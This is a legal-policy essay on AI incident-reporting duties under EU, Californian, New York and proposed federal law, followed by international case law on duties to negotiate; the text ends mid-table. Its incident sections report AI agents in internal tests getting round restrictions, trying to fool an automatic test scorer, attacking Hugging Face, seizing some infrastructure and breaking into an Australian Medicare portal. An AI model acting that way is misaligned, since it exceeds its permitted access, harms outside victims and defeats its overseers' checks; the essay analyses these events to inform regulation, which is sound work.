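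EU law similarly exempts companies from article 101 if national law requires the conduct or leaves them no room to compete, but not if it merely encourages the conduct. In a 2003 case about an Italian consortium of match manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority must set aside a national law that compels companies to break article 101. The companies cannot be fined for obeying that law before the authority's decision becomes final, but they must stop once it does.

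## What current and proposed AI laws require

Congress could remove much of the antitrust problem by ordering developers to share particular information, but it has not done so. The AI laws adopted so far mostly make developers accountable to a public authority. The EU's AI Act also requires some companies that make models to help the companies that build products on them, so a rival benefits only if it is also a customer.

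| Law | Duty | Owed to | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 55(1)(c) | Report serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, article 53(3) | Co-operate as necessary | European Commission and national authorities | An authority uses its powers | The authority sets it | The same |
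| EU AI Act, article 53(1)(b) | Explain what a model can and cannot do | Companies that build it into their own AI systems | Release of the model, or a customer's request | 14 days from a request under the Code | The same |
| EU AI Act, article 25 | Give information, technical access and other help | The company responsible for a high-risk AI system | That company uses or adapts the supplier's technology | None | Largely a matter for national law, though article 101 may cover some suppliers |
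| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Follow one's own published safety framework | The state | Continuous | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Report critical safety incidents | The state | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

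### Duties to European authorities

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under article 55(1)(c), the developer must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

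Because "without undue delay" is open to interpretation, the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) note that a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show its compliance in some other way.

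Article 53(3) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to co-operate "as necessary" with the Commission and national authorities. On its own, this duty would be as hard to apply as a contract clause that merely required two companies to co-operate on testing. But other articles specify what the Commission can demand: documents, access to a model for its own evaluation, and corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power under article 101 to fine a developer that refuses. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest possible fine would be €600 million.

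### Help along the supply chain

Article 25 comes closest to a duty between companies. It concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and it creates two duties:

- If a bank builds a system for assessing borrowers on another company's model, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the bank needs to comply with the Act.
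- If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it takes over the legal responsibility for that system. The original provider must then "closely cooperate" with it.

The original provider can avoid the second duty by stating clearly that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Trade secrets stay protected in both cases. The Act sets no deadline for the help, and its list of fines for high-risk systems does not mention article 25. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so the article will not apply before December 2027.

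Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act already places a similar duty on developers of general-purpose models, who must give documentation to companies that build on their models. Those companies may include competitors. Microsoft, for example, trains its own models but also builds OpenAI's into its products, so it can ask OpenAI for the information it needs to understand those models' abilities and limits. If OpenAI refused, Microsoft could complain to the AI Office, and the Commission would decide whether to act. But Microsoft could not use this right to learn about a model it doesn't build on, or to get help from OpenAI's engineers during an attack.

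### What the Code says about other developers

The Code's safety chapter opens with principles, including one on co-operation. Signatories "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency", for example through sharing test methods or infrastructure, and accept that co-operation may involve agreements to share information. These principles are not commitments, and none of the measures that follow obliges a developer to give a competitor anything.

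The Code does, however, require developers to pay attention to their competitors' failures. Signatories must review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases for relevant information. They must also update a model's safety report if they have reasonable grounds to think the report's reasoning no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model". So once OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, another signatory with a comparable model had reason to check whether its own safety report still held, but it could use only what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

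Cross-testing could also help a developer meet the Code's rules on outside evaluation. Signatories must generally have independent external evaluators test each new model with systemic risk, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code recommends at least 20 working days for most tests. It defines an independent evaluator as one that is free from the developer's control and does not depend on it for money, operations or management. A rival might meet that definition, though its commercial interest in a bad result would need to be managed. The Code does not require a developer to choose a rival, or a rival to accept.

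### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It has extra rules for "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The main reporting duty depends on whether there has been a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four things:

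1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

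New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which state legislators passed in May 2026, use the same definition. New York's deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in this framework are legally binding, so a developer could create something like a horizontal duty for itself. If its framework promised to send test results to other developers and it did not, California could seek up to $1 million for each violation. The other developers could not sue, because only the state's attorney general can claim the penalty. The developer could also drop the promise for the future if it published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

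Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the clause that sets the fine, as Kodama and Chen quote it, mentions only large developers. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue would therefore not face that fine if it failed to report.

Competitors learn little from the incident reports that AI developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, and the office will produce only an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Large developers must also send the office a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months, but they do not have to share it with one another.

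Two California bills from 2025 concern outside assessors. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet rules on independence. Neither bill would require a developer to let a competitor test its models or to warn a competitor of a flaw. An assessor working for several developers might notice a weakness they share, but confidentiality terms could prevent it from telling them.

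### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the states' shared definition to the attack on Hugging Face. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, and wrote within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The first three categories require actual harm, of a kind that the attack did not cause. That left the fourth, and they found each part of it uncertain:

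- **Deception.** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which may count as deceiving the developer. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
- **The test.** OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, but in a closed environment. It had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company, so this part is arguably met.
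- **Catastrophic risk.** Better autonomous hacking does make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in what models can do. A break-in that hurt nobody and cost little is a long way from mass injury.

Evidence published later strengthens the case for reporting, though not decisively. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main aim was to fool the test's automatic scorer, which looks more like deceiving the developer than stealing the answers would. OpenAI could reply that a scorer marks tests and is not part of its "controls or monitoring". The number of agents and their seizure of some of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July also make the risk look greater than it did in the first reports. California needs all three parts, and it would probably have a reasonable argument on the first two but a weaker one on the third.

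If the incident was reportable, OpenAI had until 4 August, 15 days after it recognised its role, to tell the Office of Emergency Services. New York's law did not yet apply. A report would have added little, because the state laws require hardly more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI had voluntarily published more than that on 21 July.

The European Code fits the event better because it lists cyberattacks among the breaches a developer must report, whether or not anyone is hurt. A report to the AI Office would have been due by 25 July. But OpenAI could have disputed this duty too. Although the Code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before their release, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

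Arnold and Llerena object to the design of the state laws as well as their scope. A developer has to report only after establishing that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen, although reports are meant to help people find that out. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards, even if no harm had followed. A wider duty would produce many more reports, some trivial. They reply that a brief report takes little effort, and that developers could combine less urgent events in periodic reports. For incidents still under way, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account later. This seems right for an attack like the one in July, when even OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its agents had done.

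### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had told the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released in November:

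| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent breaks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review covering billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
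| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The break-in happened on 18 June, US time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and notified the agency 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI therefore knew for about a month before it told the agency. It attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

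The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and about OpenAI's use of a mailbox for reports from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also promised to investigate why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. After 10 September, the government's own staff took a day and a half to notice the email and four more days to confirm the flaw.

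No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to give notice of the breach. The rules on data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure require the organisation that holds the data or runs the system to report, not whoever broke in. The data-breach rules also concern personal information, and there is no sign that the agent obtained any. Computer intrusion is a crime, and a taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence, but the ban does not oblige an intruder to report the intrusion. A briefing for ministers on 18 September described the breach as having no regulatory implications. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

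Foreign law would have helped little. Nobody was hurt, so, as with Hugging Face, it is unclear whether the breach met California's definition of a reportable incident. If it did, OpenAI had to report it to California by about 27 August. If the European Code applied and the breach was serious enough, OpenAI should have told the AI Office by about 17 August. Neither the California law nor the Code would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, the only organisation that could repair the portal.

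By mid-September OpenAI had reportedly given itself six business days to publish an incident that was "ready for disclosure" and 12 to publish one that needed a minor investigation. Under the first deadline, the company still decides when an incident is ready.

### Three federal proposals

Two of the main federal proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the most advanced models. A third proposal comes from Anthropic, whose representatives had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to a Politico report cited in October by CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

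| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or audits | The developer, and verifiers licensed by a federal body | The developer, an annual auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | The developer, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who hears of incidents | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A new under secretary at the Commerce Department, and states that ask to receive reports | The Commerce Department |
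| Who can stop a release | No such power reported | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not reported |

The Great American AI Act, the broadest of the three, also covers education and the workforce, and would have the Department of Homeland Security advise and protect organisations facing AI threats. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports criticism from the trade group NetChoice, which feared that audits and data-sharing would expose trade secrets, and from the consumer group Public Citizen, which warned that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

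The FRONTIER Act would shorten the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in the earlier draft to 72 hours, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would also broaden the definition of an incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, and the Medicare breach might too. But the bill's definitions do not specify when a developer has lost control. OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled the model when the agent entered the Medicare portal, because it could have ended the test at any time.

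Its rules on testing depend on the size of the company. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with that framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier, who can see the developer's unredacted records at any time. Because the thresholds count spending, they cover some companies that SB 53 does not treat as large, though a laboratory with almost no revenue would still fall below the first threshold.

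A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, or a final order lasting 90 days and renewable after a new finding. The power over internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were in internal tests. It would probably not have stopped those tests, because a catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, and because the Secretary cannot act on an event that the developer has not noticed.

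Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold but gives the final decision to a judge. This protects developers better against a political decision, but it is slower because the Commerce Department has to prepare a case. Anthropic has its own reasons to prefer a court, because in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If the draft follows the framework Anthropic published in June, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes, it would cover developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

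None of these proposals appears to contain a duty that developers owe to one another. Trahan's summary covers all nine sections of the FRONTIER Act and mentions no obligation to test a competitor's model, warn a competitor or help a victim. The bill would require each framework to incorporate widely accepted industry practices, so a method that several developers had shared might eventually become mandatory for the rest, but no developer would have to share its methods. The published accounts of the other two drafts describe only duties to authorities and evaluators.

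Some other federal bills would give companies new rights or reporting channels without requiring competitors to co-operate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two that would let people sue the developers or operators of AI agents over hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act. A victim such as Hugging Face might recover its losses, but only after the attack. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would help people to report and track flaws in AI systems. Developers could use it to warn one another, but reporting would be voluntary.

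The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but it will lapse in January with the other unfinished bills unless Congress passes it first. If its sponsors reintroduce it unchanged and it passes, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. That ban would very likely cover a state law requiring developers to warn one another of incidents, and the bill creates no such horizontal duty itself. Lau and colleagues think that states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats won full control of six more states in November.

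### Passing reports on

A report to an authority could still reach other developers if the authority had the power to forward it. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to send what they learn to vulnerable companies, since a single software flaw may expose many of them. Competitors would not have to contact each other directly, which would avoid much of the antitrust risk. Officials could also remove commercial secrets before forwarding a warning.

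Current law makes it difficult for authorities to share information from developers. The AI Act requires the AI Office to keep business secrets confidential, although it lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement. Some American states restrict how their agencies may share what developers report about using their own models internally, and Arnold and Llerena single out Illinois. An authority would also have to work quickly. In the Medicare case, five days passed between OpenAI's email and the first call to the signals agency, even though the information only had to move within one government.

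## How international tribunals judge a duty to negotiate

No AI law yet requires rival developers to agree on a common way to test their models. If one did, a judge might have to decide whether a developer that rejected every proposal had broken the law or merely bargained hard. Lord Ackner doubted in *Walford* that a court could tell the difference. International tribunals have tried to draw this distinction for a century, because states often promise to negotiate over a border, a river or a railway without promising to agree.

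### No duty to agree

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court, stated the basic rule in *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931). The First World War had wrecked a stretch of railway that later crossed the dividing line between the two countries. After a Polish general occupied the city of Vilna in 1920, Lithuania refused to repair its part. In December 1927 both governments accepted a League Council resolution recommending direct negotiations to restore good relations. They negotiated in 1928 but made no progress on the railway. Poland argued that by accepting the resolution, Lithuania had promised to reach an agreement and therefore had to reopen the railway.

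The court disagreed, holding that the two states had to start negotiations and pursue them as far as possible with a view to an agreement, but did not have to conclude one. A duty to negotiate is therefore normally an obligation of conduct. The decision was unanimous, and The Spectator's *Equal Justice* (1931) noted that the Polish judge voted against his own country's interests.

The judges did not consider whether Lithuania had negotiated honestly, because the Council had asked only whether Lithuania had to open the line. Lithuania had told them that it would keep the line shut until ownership of Vilna was settled. A later tribunal might have held that position against Lithuania.

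### Signs of bad faith

In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), an arbitral tribunal explained what a state must do when it has a duty to negotiate but need not reach an agreement. France wanted to dam a lake in the Pyrenees and divert its water to generate electricity. The water naturally drained into a river that irrigated Spanish farms, and France planned to return the same amount through a tunnel before the river reached them. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty forbade the works without its consent.

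The tribunal replied that this would give Spain a veto over what France did on its own territory, and that it would accept such a restriction only on clear and convincing evidence. States more often promise to look for an agreement and remain free to act if they do not find one. But the promise to look is a real obligation, and the tribunal gave four examples of how a state could break it:

- breaking off the talks without justification;
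- delaying abnormally;
- disregarding the procedures the two sides had agreed;
- systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

France had done none of these, and the tribunal relied heavily on how the French offers had changed. At first France proposed to pay compensation and keep the water. In 1953 it offered to return part of the water, and in 1954 all of it. It then guaranteed a minimum of 20 million cubic metres, and in 1956 it proposed to time the flow to suit Spanish farmers and to keep a reserve for dry years. Spain answered that it could accept no diversion at all, so there was no point in discussing quantities.

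France had to examine the alternatives that Spain preferred, but it did not have to design the project jointly with Spain. It could choose its own plan if it took reasonable account of Spain's interests. A state must still take reasonable account of the other side's interests in its decision even if that side's stubbornness ends the talks.

The tribunal also refused to let the talks delay the works indefinitely. In 1949 the two governments had agreed to leave the lake as it was while a joint commission of engineers studied the question, until they jointly decided otherwise. Spain treated this as a standstill with no time limit. The tribunal held that it had lapsed once the commission stopped doing useful work.

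### Meaningful negotiation

The *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases concerned the seabed off Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted boundaries on which every point was equally far from the nearest coast on either side. Because Germany's coast curves inwards, this method would have left Germany a small area. In talks in 1965 and 1966, its neighbours saw no reason to consider any other method because they believed the law required this one.

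The International Court of Justice (1969) held that the law did not. It added that states must negotiate meaningfully, and that a state fails to do so if it insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it". The earlier talks had fallen short of that standard, although the judges accused nobody of dishonesty, so a state can breach the duty even if it sincerely believes it is right.

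A state can meet this duty without giving up its main demand. In *Lake Lanoux*, France kept its plan to divert the water throughout and still passed the test, because it changed the terms that mattered most to Spanish farmers. Denmark and the Netherlands, by contrast, had treated the method as settled, which left hardly anything to discuss.

The court told the three states which principles to apply and sent them back to negotiate. In January 1971 Germany signed treaties with both neighbours that gave it more of the seabed than they had first offered.

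### "Every effort" in Guyana v Suriname

Some treaties require more than good faith. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states that have not settled a maritime boundary must "make every effort" to enter into practical provisional arrangements, such as joint oil exploration. In the meantime, they must also try not to make a final agreement harder to reach.

Guyana had licensed a Canadian company, CGX, to drill in waters that Suriname also claimed. On 3 June 2000 Surinamese patrol boats ordered the company's rig to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences, and it left. Guyana began arbitration in 2004, and each state accused the other of breaking the Convention.

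In its 2007 award, the tribunal found both Guyana and Suriname in breach. It interpreted "every effort" as requiring a conciliatory approach, with each side prepared to make concessions. Guyana had planned the drilling for some time and should have approached Suriname much earlier. The tribunal said Guyana could have given Suriname official and detailed notice, asked it to take part, let it observe, and offered to share the results and the revenue. The company's press announcements did not count as notice. Suriname threatened force when it should have tried to negotiate, or at least accepted Guyana's last-minute invitation to talk. It could have accepted on condition that the drilling stop first.

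Both states had also endangered a final agreement, Guyana by allowing exploratory drilling and Suriname by its threat. The tribunal distinguished drilling from seismic surveys, which do no lasting physical damage and may normally be carried out by one state alone. The wording of the Convention meant that the duty restricted what the two states could do during the dispute as well as how they negotiated. In *Lake Lanoux*, by contrast, the tribunal held that a state need not suspend its plans during a dispute unless it has promised to.

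### Proving bad faith

The state that alleges bad faith must prove it. The usual standard comes from the *Tacna-Arica* arbitration of 1925. Peru and Chile had agreed in 1883 that the people of two provinces would vote after ten years on which country to join, under a protocol that the governments would negotiate. They never agreed on the protocol. Peru argued that Chile had deliberately prevented the vote and so had lost its right to one. The arbitrator, US President Calvin Coolidge, rejected this argument because Peru had not proved bad faith. He held that Peru had to show more than the failure of particular negotiations. It could rely on circumstantial evidence, but the evidence had to be clear and convincing and leave bad faith as the only reasonable conclusion.

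Greece failed in a similar way in the *Interim Accord* case. It objected to its northern neighbour calling itself Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In 1995 the two states agreed to keep negotiating about the name with the help of a UN mediator. Greece also promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008 Greece opposed its neighbour's admission to NATO anyway, and the neighbour sued.

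Greece's defence was partly that the neighbour had broken the agreement first, by negotiating in bad faith. It complained that the neighbour was inflexible, had persuaded other countries to recognise it as the Republic of Macedonia, and wanted a compromise name only for dealings with Greece. The International Court of Justice (2011) rejected this defence. The agreement did not mention good faith, but the judges held that any duty to negotiate implies it. They then examined four kinds of evidence:

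- **The lack of a result.** Sixteen years without an agreement did not show that either state had broken its duty.
- **Public statements.** Leaders on both sides had sounded inflexible, which worried the judges but did not settle the question.
- **Changes of position.** The neighbour had shown some openness to other names. In 2007 Greece had accepted that a compound name could include "Macedonia". In March 2008 the mediator proposed "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)", and the neighbour was willing to put it to a referendum. Greece turned it down.
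- **The mediator's view.** He had described the two sides as negotiating in earnest shortly before the NATO summit.

The last two were probably decisive. The mediator had seen the private proposals and had no stake in who won, so his remarks were more reliable than either government's account. Without them, the judges would have had mostly speeches and two conflicting versions of what happened in the negotiations.

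The high standard of proof protects a state that negotiates honestly from an accusation by a disappointed partner, but it also protects a state that only pretends to negotiate, as long as that state does not put its intentions in writing and occasionally makes a small concession.

### When past talks create a duty

Before a tribunal can judge how a state negotiated, the claimant must show that the state had a duty to negotiate. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and the two governments have discussed Bolivia's access to the sea on and off since. In 2013 Bolivia asked the International Court of Justice to declare that Chile had to negotiate an agreement giving Bolivia sovereign access. The American Society of International Law lists eight legal bases for the claim, including bilateral agreements, Chile's own declarations and the expectations its conduct had created.

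In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), the International Court of Justice rejected all of Bolivia's arguments that Chile had a legal duty to negotiate Bolivia's sovereign access to the ocean. The vote was twelve to three. States may start and end talks as they please unless they have agreed to a duty to negotiate. The words they used, the subject and the circumstances must together show that they intended to be legally bound.

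Bolivia's best documents did not establish a duty to negotiate. In June 1950 it proposed formal negotiations on access to the sea. Chile replied that it was willing to negotiate directly towards a formula that might provide access, in return for compensation other than land. The judges found no agreement in the two notes because they used different words and did not express the same position. In 1975 the two presidents declared that they would continue a dialogue to seek solutions to Bolivia's landlocked situation, but the judges considered this language political.

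The court also rejected Bolivia's other arguments. Under the doctrine of estoppel, a state can be held to its statement if another state relied on it and suffered as a result, but Bolivia could not show that this had happened. Legitimate expectations bind governments in some disputes with foreign investors, but the judges found no general rule that they create duties between states. Bolivia also argued that its grounds were stronger taken together. The court replied that grounds which had each failed separately did not create a duty when combined.

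The result was harsh for Bolivia, which had heard similar offers for decades. But governments would have good reason to avoid friendly talks if these could create an obligation without their noticing. A state that wants a binding commitment has to ask for one explicitly while the other side is willing to give it.

### A duty to achieve disarmament

The International Court of Justice (1996) went further in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures towards nuclear disarmament. The court held that this is more than an obligation of conduct, because the parties must achieve a precise result, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, through negotiation. All 14 judges agreed that states must pursue such negotiations and bring them to a conclusion.

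The judges had been unable to settle whether a state could ever lawfully use nuclear weapons to save itself. Just before this part of the opinion, they wrote that this uncertainty was bad for international law and that the "long-promised complete nuclear disarmament" seemed the best way to end it. According to conference remarks published in 2026 by PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work for disarmament, the passage reflects the majority's failure to resolve the dispute.

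Critics object that the treaty tells its parties to pursue negotiations and does not mention concluding them. Christopher Ford, then a US non-proliferation official, argued in 2007 that the drafters had considered stronger commitments and left them out. Judge Schwebel, the court's vice-president, voted for the finding but pointed out that the UN General Assembly had not asked about it. He thought the finding obvious if it applied only to parties to the treaty and dubious if it applied to anyone else. A practical objection is that no state can produce a disarmament treaty alone, so if nine governments negotiate honestly and fail, it is unclear which of them has broken an obligation of result.

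The critics have the stronger argument on the treaty's text, but the court's view has some support. The treaty names a goal, and most of its parties gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for that promise. They would have received little in return if the nuclear powers could satisfy their duty by talking for ever. The opinion can also be read more narrowly, as ruling out endless talks with no serious attempt to finish them, and that reading fits the other cases better.

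The opinion's practical effect has been mostly political. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a campaign factsheet, cites the opinion as proof that all nuclear-armed states must complete disarmament negotiations. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the 2017 UN treaty banning nuclear weapons to the opinion and article VI. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested bombs, began proceedings against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and in 2016 the court dismissed the cases against them because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

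### What the winning side gets

A state that proves a breach usually gets a declaration that the other state broke the law. The tribunal in *Guyana v Suriname* declared both states in breach and refused Guyana compensation. It also drew the boundary, because the Convention empowered it to decide the underlying dispute. The court in the *Interim Accord* case had no such power over the dispute about Macedonia's name.

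That case also shows that a declaration of breach may change little. The judges found that Greece had broken its promise not to object to its neighbour's NATO application, but they declined to order Greece not to do it again because courts presume that states will respect a judgment. Greece kept objecting until the two governments agreed on the name North Macedonia in 2018. Its neighbour joined NATO in 2020, more than eight years after winning the case.

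Unlike Delaware's courts in PharmAthene's case, none of these tribunals put a monetary value on the agreement that honest talks might have produced. The loss would often be impossible to estimate, since nobody can say what frontier honest talks would have settled on. The injured state's one other option is to stop performing its own obligations. *Tacna-Arica* suggests that bad faith may release it from them, but if it stops and then fails to prove the bad faith, it has broken the treaty itself, as Greece found.

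Judgments also come slowly. The *Interim Accord* case took three years, *Guyana v Suriname* three and a half and Bolivia's claim more than five.

### A refusal to agree a testing protocol

Suppose two states, A and B, each have a frontier developer. The states sign a treaty under which they "shall negotiate in good faith a joint protocol for testing frontier models before release", and they accept arbitration. A proposes that each state's testers get 20 working days to test any unreleased model with its filters switched off. B refuses, and after a year there is no protocol.

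The treaty clearly creates a duty to negotiate, so A avoids Bolivia's difficulty. But the refusal and the missing protocol prove nothing by themselves. The arbitrators would want to know what B did during the year:

| What the record shows | Likely finding | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| B says its secrecy laws forbid the access, and offers to run A's tests itself while A's staff watch | No breach | *Lake Lanoux*: B keeps its main position but tries to meet A's interest |
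| At six meetings B offers only models that are already on sale, and will discuss nothing else | Probably a breach | *North Sea* |
| B does not reply for eight months and gives no reason | Probably a breach | *Lake Lanoux*: abnormal delay |
| B's minister promises voters that foreigners will never test its models, while officials exchange serious drafts | Probably no breach | *Interim Accord* |
| Each side presents its own text and refuses to discuss the other's | Probably a breach by both | *North Sea* |
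| B's developer releases a new model during the talks | Probably no breach, unless the treaty forbids it | *Lake Lanoux*; contrast *Guyana v Suriname* |

The second situation is the most likely to cause a real dispute. B would answer that it was protecting national security, not being stubborn, and the arbitrators would be reluctant to tell a government what it must reveal. A's case would be much stronger if it had offered alternatives, such as testing at B's own site or leaving out the most sensitive abilities, and B had rejected each one without giving a reason. Minutes of the meetings would help A prove this, but a neutral chair's account of them would be better evidence.

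A should also watch its own conduct. If it walks out after two meetings because it thinks B is stalling, B can accuse it of breaking off talks without justification. If it keeps demanding 20 days with the filters off and considers nothing less, it is doing what it accuses B of.

If A wins, the arbitrators will probably declare that B broke its duty and tell both sides to resume negotiations. They cannot write the protocol themselves unless the treaty allows it. By then, the model that A wanted to test will probably have been on sale for most of the three years of proceedings.

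## How international tribunals judge duties to notify, consult and study risks jointly

Proving that a state negotiated in bad faith requires strong evidence of what happened in private meetings. It is usually easier to prove that a state sent a warning late or not at all. Treaties on shared rivers and seas therefore often break the general duty to co-operate into smaller steps, many of which produce a dated document.

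The breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows why a specific duty is easier to judge than a general one. If the law had required OpenAI to give notice within five days of finding the breach, a judge could have compared two dates, 11 August and 10 September. With a duty only to "co-operate" with the Australian government, the two sides could have argued at length about what that required.

### The steps in the law of the sea

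The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) contains both kinds of duty. Under article 197, states "shall cooperate" in drawing up international rules to protect the marine environment. Under article 123, states around an enclosed or semi-enclosed sea, such as the Baltic, "should" co-operate with one another and must "endeavour" to co-ordinate how they protect the environment. A state could claim to have complied with both articles by attending one conference, even if it then ignored its neighbours.

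Other articles are more specific:

| Step | Source | What a state must do | What a judge can check |
|---|---|---|---|
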